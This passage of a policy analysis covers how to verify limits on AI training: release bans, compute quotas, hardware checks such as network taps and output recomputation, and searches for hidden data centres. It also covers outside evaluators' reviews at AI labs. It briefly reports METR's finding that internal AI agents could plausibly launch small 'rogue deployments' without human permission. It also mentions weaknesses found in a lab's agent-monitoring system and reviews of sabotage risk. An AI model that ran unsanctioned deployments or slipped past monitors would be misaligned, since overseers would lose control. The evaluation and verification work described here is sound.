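The treaty's negotiators also had a different aim. They wanted to stop countries from building defences, and research that stayed in the laboratory did not defeat that aim. Under a training limit, hidden training would itself be a violation. The treaty is some evidence that countries can verify a ban on release, but it gives no reason to expect the ban to stop training.

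### One company, one country or all major developers

If only one company were banned from releasing new models, its customers could move to rivals with newer ones. The company would lose money quickly and would have a strong reason to keep training so that it could win customers back. Total training across the industry might hardly change.

A ban in one country would shift business to developers abroad, who could also take domestic customers unless the ban covered foreign models sold there. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability. The group thinks China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered.

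That estimate is for a halt in development. A release ban would have a different effect, because American developers could go on training in private while Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil. The American lead might even grow if the companies could prevent theft of their models. A government worried about its rival might prefer a release ban because it lets training continue, but the ban would then be a poor way to reassure that rival.

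If a ban covered all the major developers, no company would lose customers to a competitor's newer model. That would relieve some of the pressure to cut short safety tests. Alaga and Schuett observed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that developers have an incentive to deploy models quickly, while testing for dangerous capabilities takes time. But old models would also keep their value for longer, and developers could spend some of the income on private training. Since none could see inside the others' data centres, each would have to consider that the others might still be training to prepare for the end of the ban.

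### Adding limits on internal use

A release ban could still slow developers that depend on commercial funding. Without new models to sell, they would find it harder to raise money for the next data centre, and small companies with one product might abandon frontier training. The effect would grow with the length of the ban, and would be greatest for developers with little research of their own that an unreleased model could speed up.

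Some proposals restrict development and release together. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would stop training that model and similar ones. It would also hold back their release, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would then do the same. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should also stop the related research itself.

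AI Futures Project would begin with a temporary pause that explicitly includes internal models. For a longer slowdown, it suggests that developers spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. In its example, the remaining 5% goes to making models more capable. A developer with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 for this, so a training run that used to occupy all its chips for one month would take 20 months. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as another 5% of compute would.

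This allocation complements a release ban because it puts the chips to other use. Developers could keep earning money from permitted models but could not move spare chips to private training. They might try to disguise training work as customers' work, for example by paying an outside company to generate training data on a permitted model. To prevent this, AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

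The group's alternative is to limit which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it for research. Under a long release ban, however, a model trained early in the ban would become available for internal research after nine months, while the public still could not use it. The parties could avoid this by allowing only models on the release ban's list to help with AI research. Inspectors would then have to verify which model was doing the research, which is one of the claims that Amodo suggests checking.

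Outsiders could not check these internal limits by looking at what a company sells. To check the nine-month rule, auditors would have to examine an AI model's activity and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to check the compute shares if a government imposed harsh penalties. But it would prefer auditors inside the companies, with the same access as privileged employees, to confirm that the compute reported as serving customers was really doing so.

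## How hardware-based checks compare

Auditors can read a developer's job logs to check whether its chips are serving customers, but the developer controls the software that writes those logs. Hardware-based checks rely instead on physical measurements and restrictions. Inspectors might record the data passing through a cable, test what a chip holds in memory, or unplug the cables that training needs. These checks mainly test whether the developer has accurately and completely reported the work done by its declared chips.

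### From unplugging cables to testing memory

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes five checks, the simplest of which is to remove the fast links between server racks. Technicians would unplug cables such as InfiniBand, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and leave copper connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second, 4,000 times less. Chips inside a rack could still exchange data at full speed, so each rack could keep serving customers, but an ordinary training run across many racks would slow down. Inspectors could see that the cables were gone, but would have to return to check that nobody had replaced them.

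A tighter limit needs a network tap, a device on the cable that measures or copies the traffic. Clymer suggests limiting each rack of about 100 H100-equivalent chips to 100 kilobytes a second. He bases this on Google, which he says processed 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million such chips. That is about 6,000 tokens a second for each rack, or 20 to 25 kilobytes of text a second, so the limit would leave room for text services but not for video. A 10-gigabyte set of corrections to a model's weights would take about 28 hours to send, and ordinary training needs thousands of these exchanges, one after another. However, developers can reorganise training to need much less communication.

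Inspectors therefore also need to know what the traffic contains, which they can learn by recomputing a sample of outputs. The developer declares the model and software it is running, and taps record what enters and leaves each server. The inspectors then run the declared model on randomly chosen recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If the server was doing something else, the results should differ.

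Results can also differ when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. Clymer wrote that the prototypes of the time tolerated mismatches in 1% of outputs. A developer could use that 1% to smuggle out other data. Under the traffic limit above, this would allow 1 kilobyte a second, or about 86 megabytes a day, from each rack.

Hidden data can also build up inside a server, so inspectors might regularly erase its memory. They send the server a short number, which it must use to calculate enough random-looking data to fill the memory. They then ask for randomly chosen pieces of that data and time the replies. A server that had kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing pieces, which would delay its reply. Afterwards, the developer reloads its approved model through a fast channel that accepts only listed models.

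The wipe has to be almost complete, because a small 1-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of the 19,200 gigabytes of memory in a rack of 100 Nvidia B100 chips. Clymer thinks wipes may be impractical because inspectors may not know about every place where a machine can store data.

Inspectors can also check whether the declared work accounts for a rack's full capacity. Clymer calls this proof of work when it concerns computation and proof of memory when it concerns storage. The inspectors rerun some requests, measure what each one needs, and compare the estimated total with the rack's capacity. For example, 100 chips can supply 2,400 chip-hours a day. If the recorded requests would need 2,300, the inspectors have accounted for 96%, and the developer could have used at most 100 chip-hours for something else. This resembles reconciling job logs, except that inspectors measure the work themselves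 instead of relying on job labels. Even when the developer is honest, a large share of the computing capacity may be unaccounted for, because chips spend time waiting for data and for customers.

The commenter who suggested document inspection and release bans to Clymer also proposed checking that chips hold only the weights of registered models, meaning models that existed before the limit. These weights would take up so much of a chip's memory that it had no room for the intermediate values that training produces. Inspectors would also copy the memory from time to time and look for unregistered models, which would stop developers from training a new one from scratch.

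This check works only if registered weights nearly fill the memory. A 1,000-gigabyte model would leave most of the example rack's memory free. Developers have a legitimate use for that space, because a model needs working memory for each customer's conversation. Inspectors would also have to run their software on the developer's machines, so they would be trusting hardware that the developer controls.

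### How strict the checks would have to be

Clymer concluded that the prototypes he knew of would hardly slow training. With the training methods of the time, he would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if inspectors achieved at least one of these results:

- They account for more than 95% of computation or memory.
- They wipe memory every few minutes.
- They cut hidden output capacity below 0.01% of traffic.

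The 95% threshold is based on his guess that a developer might have about 5% of its compute in secret data centres. If inspectors leave less than 5% of the declared chips' work unexplained, the developer gains little by cheating on those chips as well. The threshold would be too loose if the secret share were much smaller than 5%, because the unexplained work would then be the developer's main opportunity to cheat.

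The threshold for memory wipes depends on the traffic limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 3-gigabyte part of a model takes more than eight hours to enter a rack, so a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it finished loading. The output threshold would limit a developer to 10 bytes a second from each rack, or less than a megabyte a day.

Clymer estimated that these stricter measures would take about a year to put in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them, unless AI systems were rapidly speeding up the research. He had studied the question for about a week, so the thresholds are best read as rough engineering targets.

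When he published the post, he knew of no prototype that met any of them and was unsure whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. He later added a note saying that, after more thought and conversations, he believed they could. He expected engineers to prototype some of the measures within a few months, and said proof of memory and output recomputation would probably work.

### What engineers have built since

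Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system for output recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system combines network taps with DiFR, the method described earlier that repeats a request with the same random numbers. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's article, from summer 2026, gives no error rates for either system, so it provides no evidence that they meet Clymer's thresholds.

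More precise recomputation would leave less room for hidden data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce outputs exactly if the developer records a few details, such as how many requests a chip handled together. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software not yet optimised for speed. If the method worked on the largest models, inspectors would no longer have to tolerate the 1% of mismatches.

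Memory wipes are further from meeting their threshold. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a pod, a group of connected servers, takes tens of minutes, and that clearing its solid-state drives takes hours. A data centre that had to wipe its machines every few minutes would therefore have no time for other work. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, so a server might pass the test by borrowing memory from the machine next to it.

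Recording traffic is the most familiar part of the technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network. Those devices did not have to withstand sabotage by a hostile government, but devices used to inspect AI data centres would.

### Checking outputs without revealing them

Another commenter asked Clymer whether recomputation would force a developer to share its model's weights with an adversary. Clymer agreed it was a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it, so that inspectors never hold the whole model.

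Cankaya proposes a different arrangement, in which the secrets stay in the developer's building:

1. Taps calculate fingerprints of all the traffic leaving or entering a group of servers. Only the fingerprints go to the inspectors, and the developer keeps the traffic itself.
2. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random. The developer has to feed the matching traffic into a set of isolated computers on its own site.
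3. At least three separate systems repeat the work. The developer trusts one of them, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. If the systems agree, a short result leaves the building. Both sides receive an identical copy, so the inspectors' machine cannot add stolen information to the message without the developer seeing it.

A developer that cannot produce traffic that matches a fingerprint fails the check immediately. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves and an investigation begins.

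Cankaya's design is meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or changing the layout. The parts that both sides must inspect in Cankaya's design are simpler, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres.

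The design is a draft, and it shifts much of the difficulty to guarding the isolated computers. They would handle model weights and customers' data, so even a very slow leak to the inspectors could matter. Both sides would also need to control who entered the data centre and watch for equipment that bypassed the taps. Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%.

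False alarms are a political problem as well as a technical one. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip. If inspectors checked a million outputs a day and innocent faults spoiled one in 100,000, they would face ten false alarms daily. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes safer if everyone dismisses anomalies as malfunctions, and that the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Before the agreement took effect, the two sides would need to learn the normal rate of faults and decide how to investigate mismatches beyond that rate.

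### Six layers of verification and their readiness

Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme are technical (chip security features, network taps, and sensors), and three depend on people. Each layer should eventually be able to verify an agreement on its own, so states could use several and still verify the agreement if one failed.

Checks built into the chip could give inspectors the most precise evidence. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. A chip with both could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Some chips already have versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on private computation.

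Their security record is poor, however. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. Engineers often cannot fix a flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They expect current chips, and probably the next generation, to have flaws that a determined state could exploit.

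Inspectors could buy taps from suppliers they trust and add them to existing data centres. Taps on the links between racks or servers would miss some of the communication between chips. To capture all of it, manufacturers would have to redesign parts that sit next to the chips, or even in the same package. Taps are also of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the inspectors lack the key.

Sensors are the least precise of the technical methods. Inspectors would compare a chip's power use or heat with what its declared work should produce, looking for signs such as unexplained extra power. For narrow margins of error, they might need a sensor on every chip, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that puts Nvidia's 2024 H100 shipments at 1.5 to 2 million. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for hidden work. Researchers also have not finished developing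 the methods needed to compare sensor readings with declared work.

The people-based layers are the quickest to set up. They can also protect the technical layers, because a government needs engineers to sabotage a chip or swap a sensor, and any of them might reveal it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, takes a similar view of the technology's readiness. It rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would need special-purpose devices in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential comparisons.

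Harack and colleagues' figure of five years is much longer than Clymer's estimate of one year, partly because their goals differ. Clymer asks what would slow training with current methods for long enough to develop something better. Harack and colleagues want verification that still works if training methods improve quickly and developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss.

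### The three approaches side by side

Nobody has tested document inspection, release bans and hardware-based checks against one another, so several entries in this comparison are judgements.

| | Document inspection | Release ban | Hardware-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Staff planned and ran only permitted work | Outsiders can use only listed models | Declared chips did only the declared work |
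| Time to deploy | Weeks for a first audit at a willing company | Days, if the government already has the legal power | Up to a year to remove cables and limit traffic; one to five years for stricter checks |
| Secrets exposed | Many, including code, research plans and messages | Few, mainly fingerprints of models | Few if confidential designs work; otherwise weights and customers' data |
| Dependence on cooperation | High: the developer must keep its files and open them | Low for spotting a public release | High: the developer must admit devices and inspectors |
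| Likely false alarms | Mislabelled jobs, gaps in logs, ambiguous messages | Compressed models, changed instructions | Rounding differences, faulty devices |
| Against a company | Strong if courts can punish lying and staff can report it | Strong against sales, weak against internal use | Strong on declared chips, if tests succeed |
| Against a state | Weak against a small, loyal team with separate records | Weak, since a state can use a model without releasing it | Potentially strong on declared chips, but unproven |

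Documents and hardware checks complement each other. Documents can show the purpose of a job, which chip measurements cannot. An inspector who reads that a cluster spent March serving customers can check that claim against recorded traffic.

A release ban would weaken the incentive to train. It would also help the hardware checks, because inspectors could use its fixed list to see which models they should be recomputing.

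### Looking for undeclared data centres

None of the three approaches works well at a site that inspectors do not know about. Inspectors cannot tap its cables or ask for its logs, and its models may never reach the public. They have to find the site first, or at least notice that chips are missing.

In chip-supply accounting, inspectors add up the chips that manufacturers have produced and subtract those they can find at declared sites or confirm as destroyed. Suppose manufacturers made 10 million chips, inspectors located 9.4 million, and disposal records covered another 300,000. The remaining 300,000 would be only 3% of the total, but they could finish the 90-day run in the earlier example in three days if the work divided perfectly.

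AI Frontiers is optimistic about this method because so few companies make advanced chips. It would add satellite images and electricity data as a precaution. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They see chips already in circulation as a challenge, since nobody tracked them from the start. A state that makes its own chips could also falsify production records, so inspectors would need access to its factories.

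*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to look for a hidden data centre without the host government's permission. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, which is enough to identify specialised cooling equipment. Infrared images can show heat from the chips. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear sites and to plan inspections. Governments can also check customs records for a surge in chip imports that a region's declared data centres do not explain.

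A determined state can make all of this harder. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might build data centres underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or rely on older and locally made chips. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, so a state that hired one would give more outsiders a chance to report it.

Electricity data work best for detecting large sites. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the figure used earlier, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which a grid operator would be unlikely to miss. A site with 1,000 chips draws only 1.4 megawatts and could look like an ordinary industrial customer, yet it could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about a month. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations, and that a state could hide consumption by putting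 its data centre inside a power plant.

These methods are more useful together. A shortfall in the chip accounts shows that hardware is missing but not where it went, while a satellite image shows a hot building but not what is inside. If both point to the same region, inspectors have a reason to request a visit.

### Do rival states need new technology?

Between rival states, inspectors may face a government that has the cooperation of all its companies, which is the case Cankaya designs for. Such a government could order staff to lie, rewrite logs and feed false readings into a company's own monitoring systems. This is the main argument for equipment that doesn't rely on trusting the other side's people or machines. Secrecy is another argument for such equipment. Baker and colleagues note that governments historically would not accept inspection methods if they leaked secrets that create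 serious security risks.

AI Frontiers acknowledges that private verification technology is not ready. It mentions physical attacks that could deceive monitors about the work a chip is doing, either by stealing the chip's secret keys or by using lasers to change individual bits. It concludes that governments should stop waiting for this technology and accept the loss of secrecy that whole-lab inspection involves.

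The article argues that inspections would reduce secrecy less than it seems, because AI companies already leak information. Employees change jobs, publish research and share breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and spies can get the rest through bribery or hacking. A government that refused inspections would still struggle to protect its projects from theft and sabotage.

That argument is stronger for training methods than for the other information held in a data centre. A government that expects to lose some secrets to spies may still refuse to hand over all of them, because its rival would gain at once what spies might take years to collect. Much of the data may also belong to others. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it. Neither government seems likely to let the other's inspectors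 read the requests that its army and intelligence agencies send to AI systems.

Whole-lab inspection also relies on systems the companies already operate. Inspectors on site can count racks and question engineers, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. If the government controls both the logs and the staff, all of the inspectors' sources may support the same false account.

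But giving up secrecy would also make the hardware checks much easier. If inspectors could take a copy of the declared model, they could recompute outputs on their own machines, without the isolated computers and fibre splitters in Cankaya's design. They would still need reliable taps. Much of the research is therefore needed because states want to hide their models, and the dispute is largely about how much they would reveal to get an agreement.

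AI Frontiers has the stronger case when a government inspects companies on its own territory, because the law can compel access and protect staff who talk. Between rival countries, human access could begin sooner than strict hardware checks, and removing cables would add a restriction that inspectors can see. Calling this combination robust against a state would be an overstatement, and AI Frontiers itself expects the two countries to use the time they gain to work on more thorough technical methods.

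### What several checks could catch together

Weak checks can be useful in combination. Suppose, purely for illustration, that document inspection catches 50% of breaches, hardware checks catch 40% and outside tests of released models catch 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that a breach escapes all of them is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21,

so together they catch 79%.

Suppose that half of all breaches happen at sites that none of the three can detect. The overall figure falls to 0.5 × 79%, or about 40%. Perfect checks at the detectable sites would raise it only to 50%. Cutting the share of breaches at undetected sites from a half to a quarter would raise it to 59% with the same imperfect checks, so in this example inspectors would do better to spend any additional money on finding sites.

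Assuming that the checks fail independently is optimistic, because a government that can silence employees can probably falsify logs too, so the checks may fail together. In the worst case, the other methods would find no breaches that document inspection misses, and the three together would find only 50% of breaches at the visible sites.

Baker and colleagues point out that a party trying to avoid detection will cheat on the claim with the weakest check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check detects the violation. For example, a state with enough chips at an unseen site has no reason to split its violations between that site and others.

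A lower chance of detection requires a larger penalty to deter cheating. By the earlier inequality, the penalty has to exceed about 1.3 times the gain from cheating if the chance of detection is 79%, and 2.5 times the gain if it is 40%.

### Detecting a breach in time

Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to arrive before a country has gained a meaningful advantage, so a high chance of eventual detection may not be enough. The faster the violator can train, the sooner inspectors must detect the violation. To have a 90% chance of catching a 90-day run before it ends, inspectors need about a 2.5% chance of detecting it each day. For the six-day run on 150,000 hidden chips, they need about a 32% chance each day.

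Each step uses up some of that time. Suppose inspectors collect samples once a week, analyse them in two days and give the developer five days to explain a mismatch. The deadline could then fall two weeks after a breach began. This would be quick enough for the 90-day run, but the six-day run would have finished more than a week earlier. For the largest clusters, inspectors would therefore need continuous recording, automatic analysis and deadlines measured in hours.

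The parties would also need a way to stop the work while they argued about it. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, including requests for clarification, focused investigations and temporary pauses of compute clusters. An automatic pause would prevent a developer from finishing a run during the dispute. It would also interrupt honest customers after every false alarm, so the parties could accept it only if false alarms were rare.

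Cankaya's stored fingerprints would let inspectors recheck old traffic with better software. A developer could not be sure that a trick inspectors missed today would still escape them in a year, which might deter it from trying. But if inspectors discovered the breach a year later, the model would already be finished, and the developer might have copied it many times.

Inspectors cannot record traffic at a hidden site, so the most useful warnings come before training begins. Chips may fail to reach their declared buyer, or a large building with heavy cooling equipment may appear where nobody has declared a data centre. If inspectors follow up either sign promptly, they might reach the site before its operators switch on the chips.

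## What outside reviewers have seen inside AI companies

Many of the strict hardware checks are still prototypes, but outsiders have already read AI companies' internal records. During 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The reviewers described here wanted to know how dangerous a company's models were, how well the company monitored its AI agents, or how fast its research was moving. None tried to verify a limit on training compute. Their work is still the best available trial of document inspection because, like inspectors checking such a limit, they needed companies to share internal records and let them publish their findings.

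### Four companies in one month

The broadest exercise covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside the four companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly it was progressing.

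METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the process to run periodically rather than at product launches. Inspectors would need the same approach under a release ban, because the most important models would be unreleased.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. In the public report, METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

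A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved any information for publication, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot for robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its choices.

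These terms would not work under a training limit. A company that had broken the limit could hand over some records, learn what interested the reviewers, and quietly withdraw. Rivals would also want the comparison that METR avoided, because each accepts the limit only if the others obey it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

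Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on additional non-public material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Reviewers who depended on a company's goodwill could therefore still publish an unfavourable judgement.

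Reviewers had varying amounts of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the October review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under a training limit, this kind of review could test whether a company's account was consistent, but not whether it matched the job logs.

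For a November review of another section of the August report, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by then. The October and November reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them does not show how much difference the extra access made.

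### What METR learned about Anthropic's training

The November review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this study came closest to examining compute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

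METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

That finding is little help in judging whether Anthropic would have met a limit, because a limit applies to the amount of compute and METR was explaining a change in speed. If a developer's largest training run uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that figure doubles every year, the growth rate stays constant, but after two years the largest run uses 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

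METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs had finished between July and October. Nobody watching Anthropic's products would have known when these runs ended, so this kind of access could fill the main gap left by a release ban. However, METR knew the models by codenames that differed from Anthropic's internal ones. Inspectors who had only those codenames could not use them to search job logs or staff messages. They would need the internal names or fingerprints of the model files.

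In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

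Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR.

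His argument would also apply to a training limit, since another company might learn how to train more efficiently from the records that prove one company's compliance. But because of the redactions, outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A total of chip-hours needs less interpretation. Inspectors could report whether a company had stayed under the limit without revealing how it trained its models.

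### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring and restricting its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

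OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. In some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could independently disclose that redactions had been made, but in this one they could not, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

The pilot may have overlapped with OpenAI's two-week training pause, which has no published start date. But the researchers were testing the monitoring system, so their work does not confirm the pause. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. Inspectors checking a training limit would also face changing systems, so they would have to return or keep watching.

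Escorts and company laptops protect trade secrets, but they can also show a company what its reviewers suspect. If a reviewer searched for the name of a hidden project on a laptop the company monitored, the company would know which records to remove next.

The two nonprofits also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, Reuters reported. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of reviewers noticing incomplete records. However, they already knew about the attack, whereas inspectors looking for secret training might have no known event to start from. The late delivery also does not show that OpenAI deliberately withheld the transcripts.

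### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reviewers who work inside a company in this way are called embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

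METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Reviewers need Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Reviewers need no approval; Anthropic may redact, and they may challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

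Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture. METR may describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it was justified, as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, as Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes. METR also wanted reviewers to be open about redactions and limits on their access.

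News reports differ on whether METR itself can see material in the three categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact such material from publications. A later Reuters report says METR still has no access to any of the three.

The difference would matter under a training limit because a model's architecture provides a second way to estimate its training compute. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. A model that used 200 billion weights and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about

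6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors could compare this with the chip-hours in the job logs. They would need to see the architecture to do so, but even if they were barred from publishing its details, they could still report whether the two estimates agreed.

Anthropic lists "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that it cannot share publicly. It says it gives evaluators deep access to its information so they can report reasoned conclusions about the risks. An audit of compute could work the same way, but the October announcement commits METR only to publishing risk assessments. McCandlish said the November study was separate from the embedded evaluations, so the study's heavy redactions do not show how Anthropic will apply the new terms.

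### Who controls what reviewers publish

Shortly before that announcement, Reuters reported a dispute over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. They said the companies feared that embedded reviewers might take secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

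Anthropic said that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. In the summer pilot, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

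The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Some of the proposed precautions would weaken verification, though. Having company employees watch embedded reviewers at work would make confidential interviews difficult. Barring reviewers embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would prevent a single team from comparing the two companies' records, which inspectors might need to do if one company trained part of a model on the other's chips.

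The same fact can also be a trade secret and evidence of risk. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for evaluators to have control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

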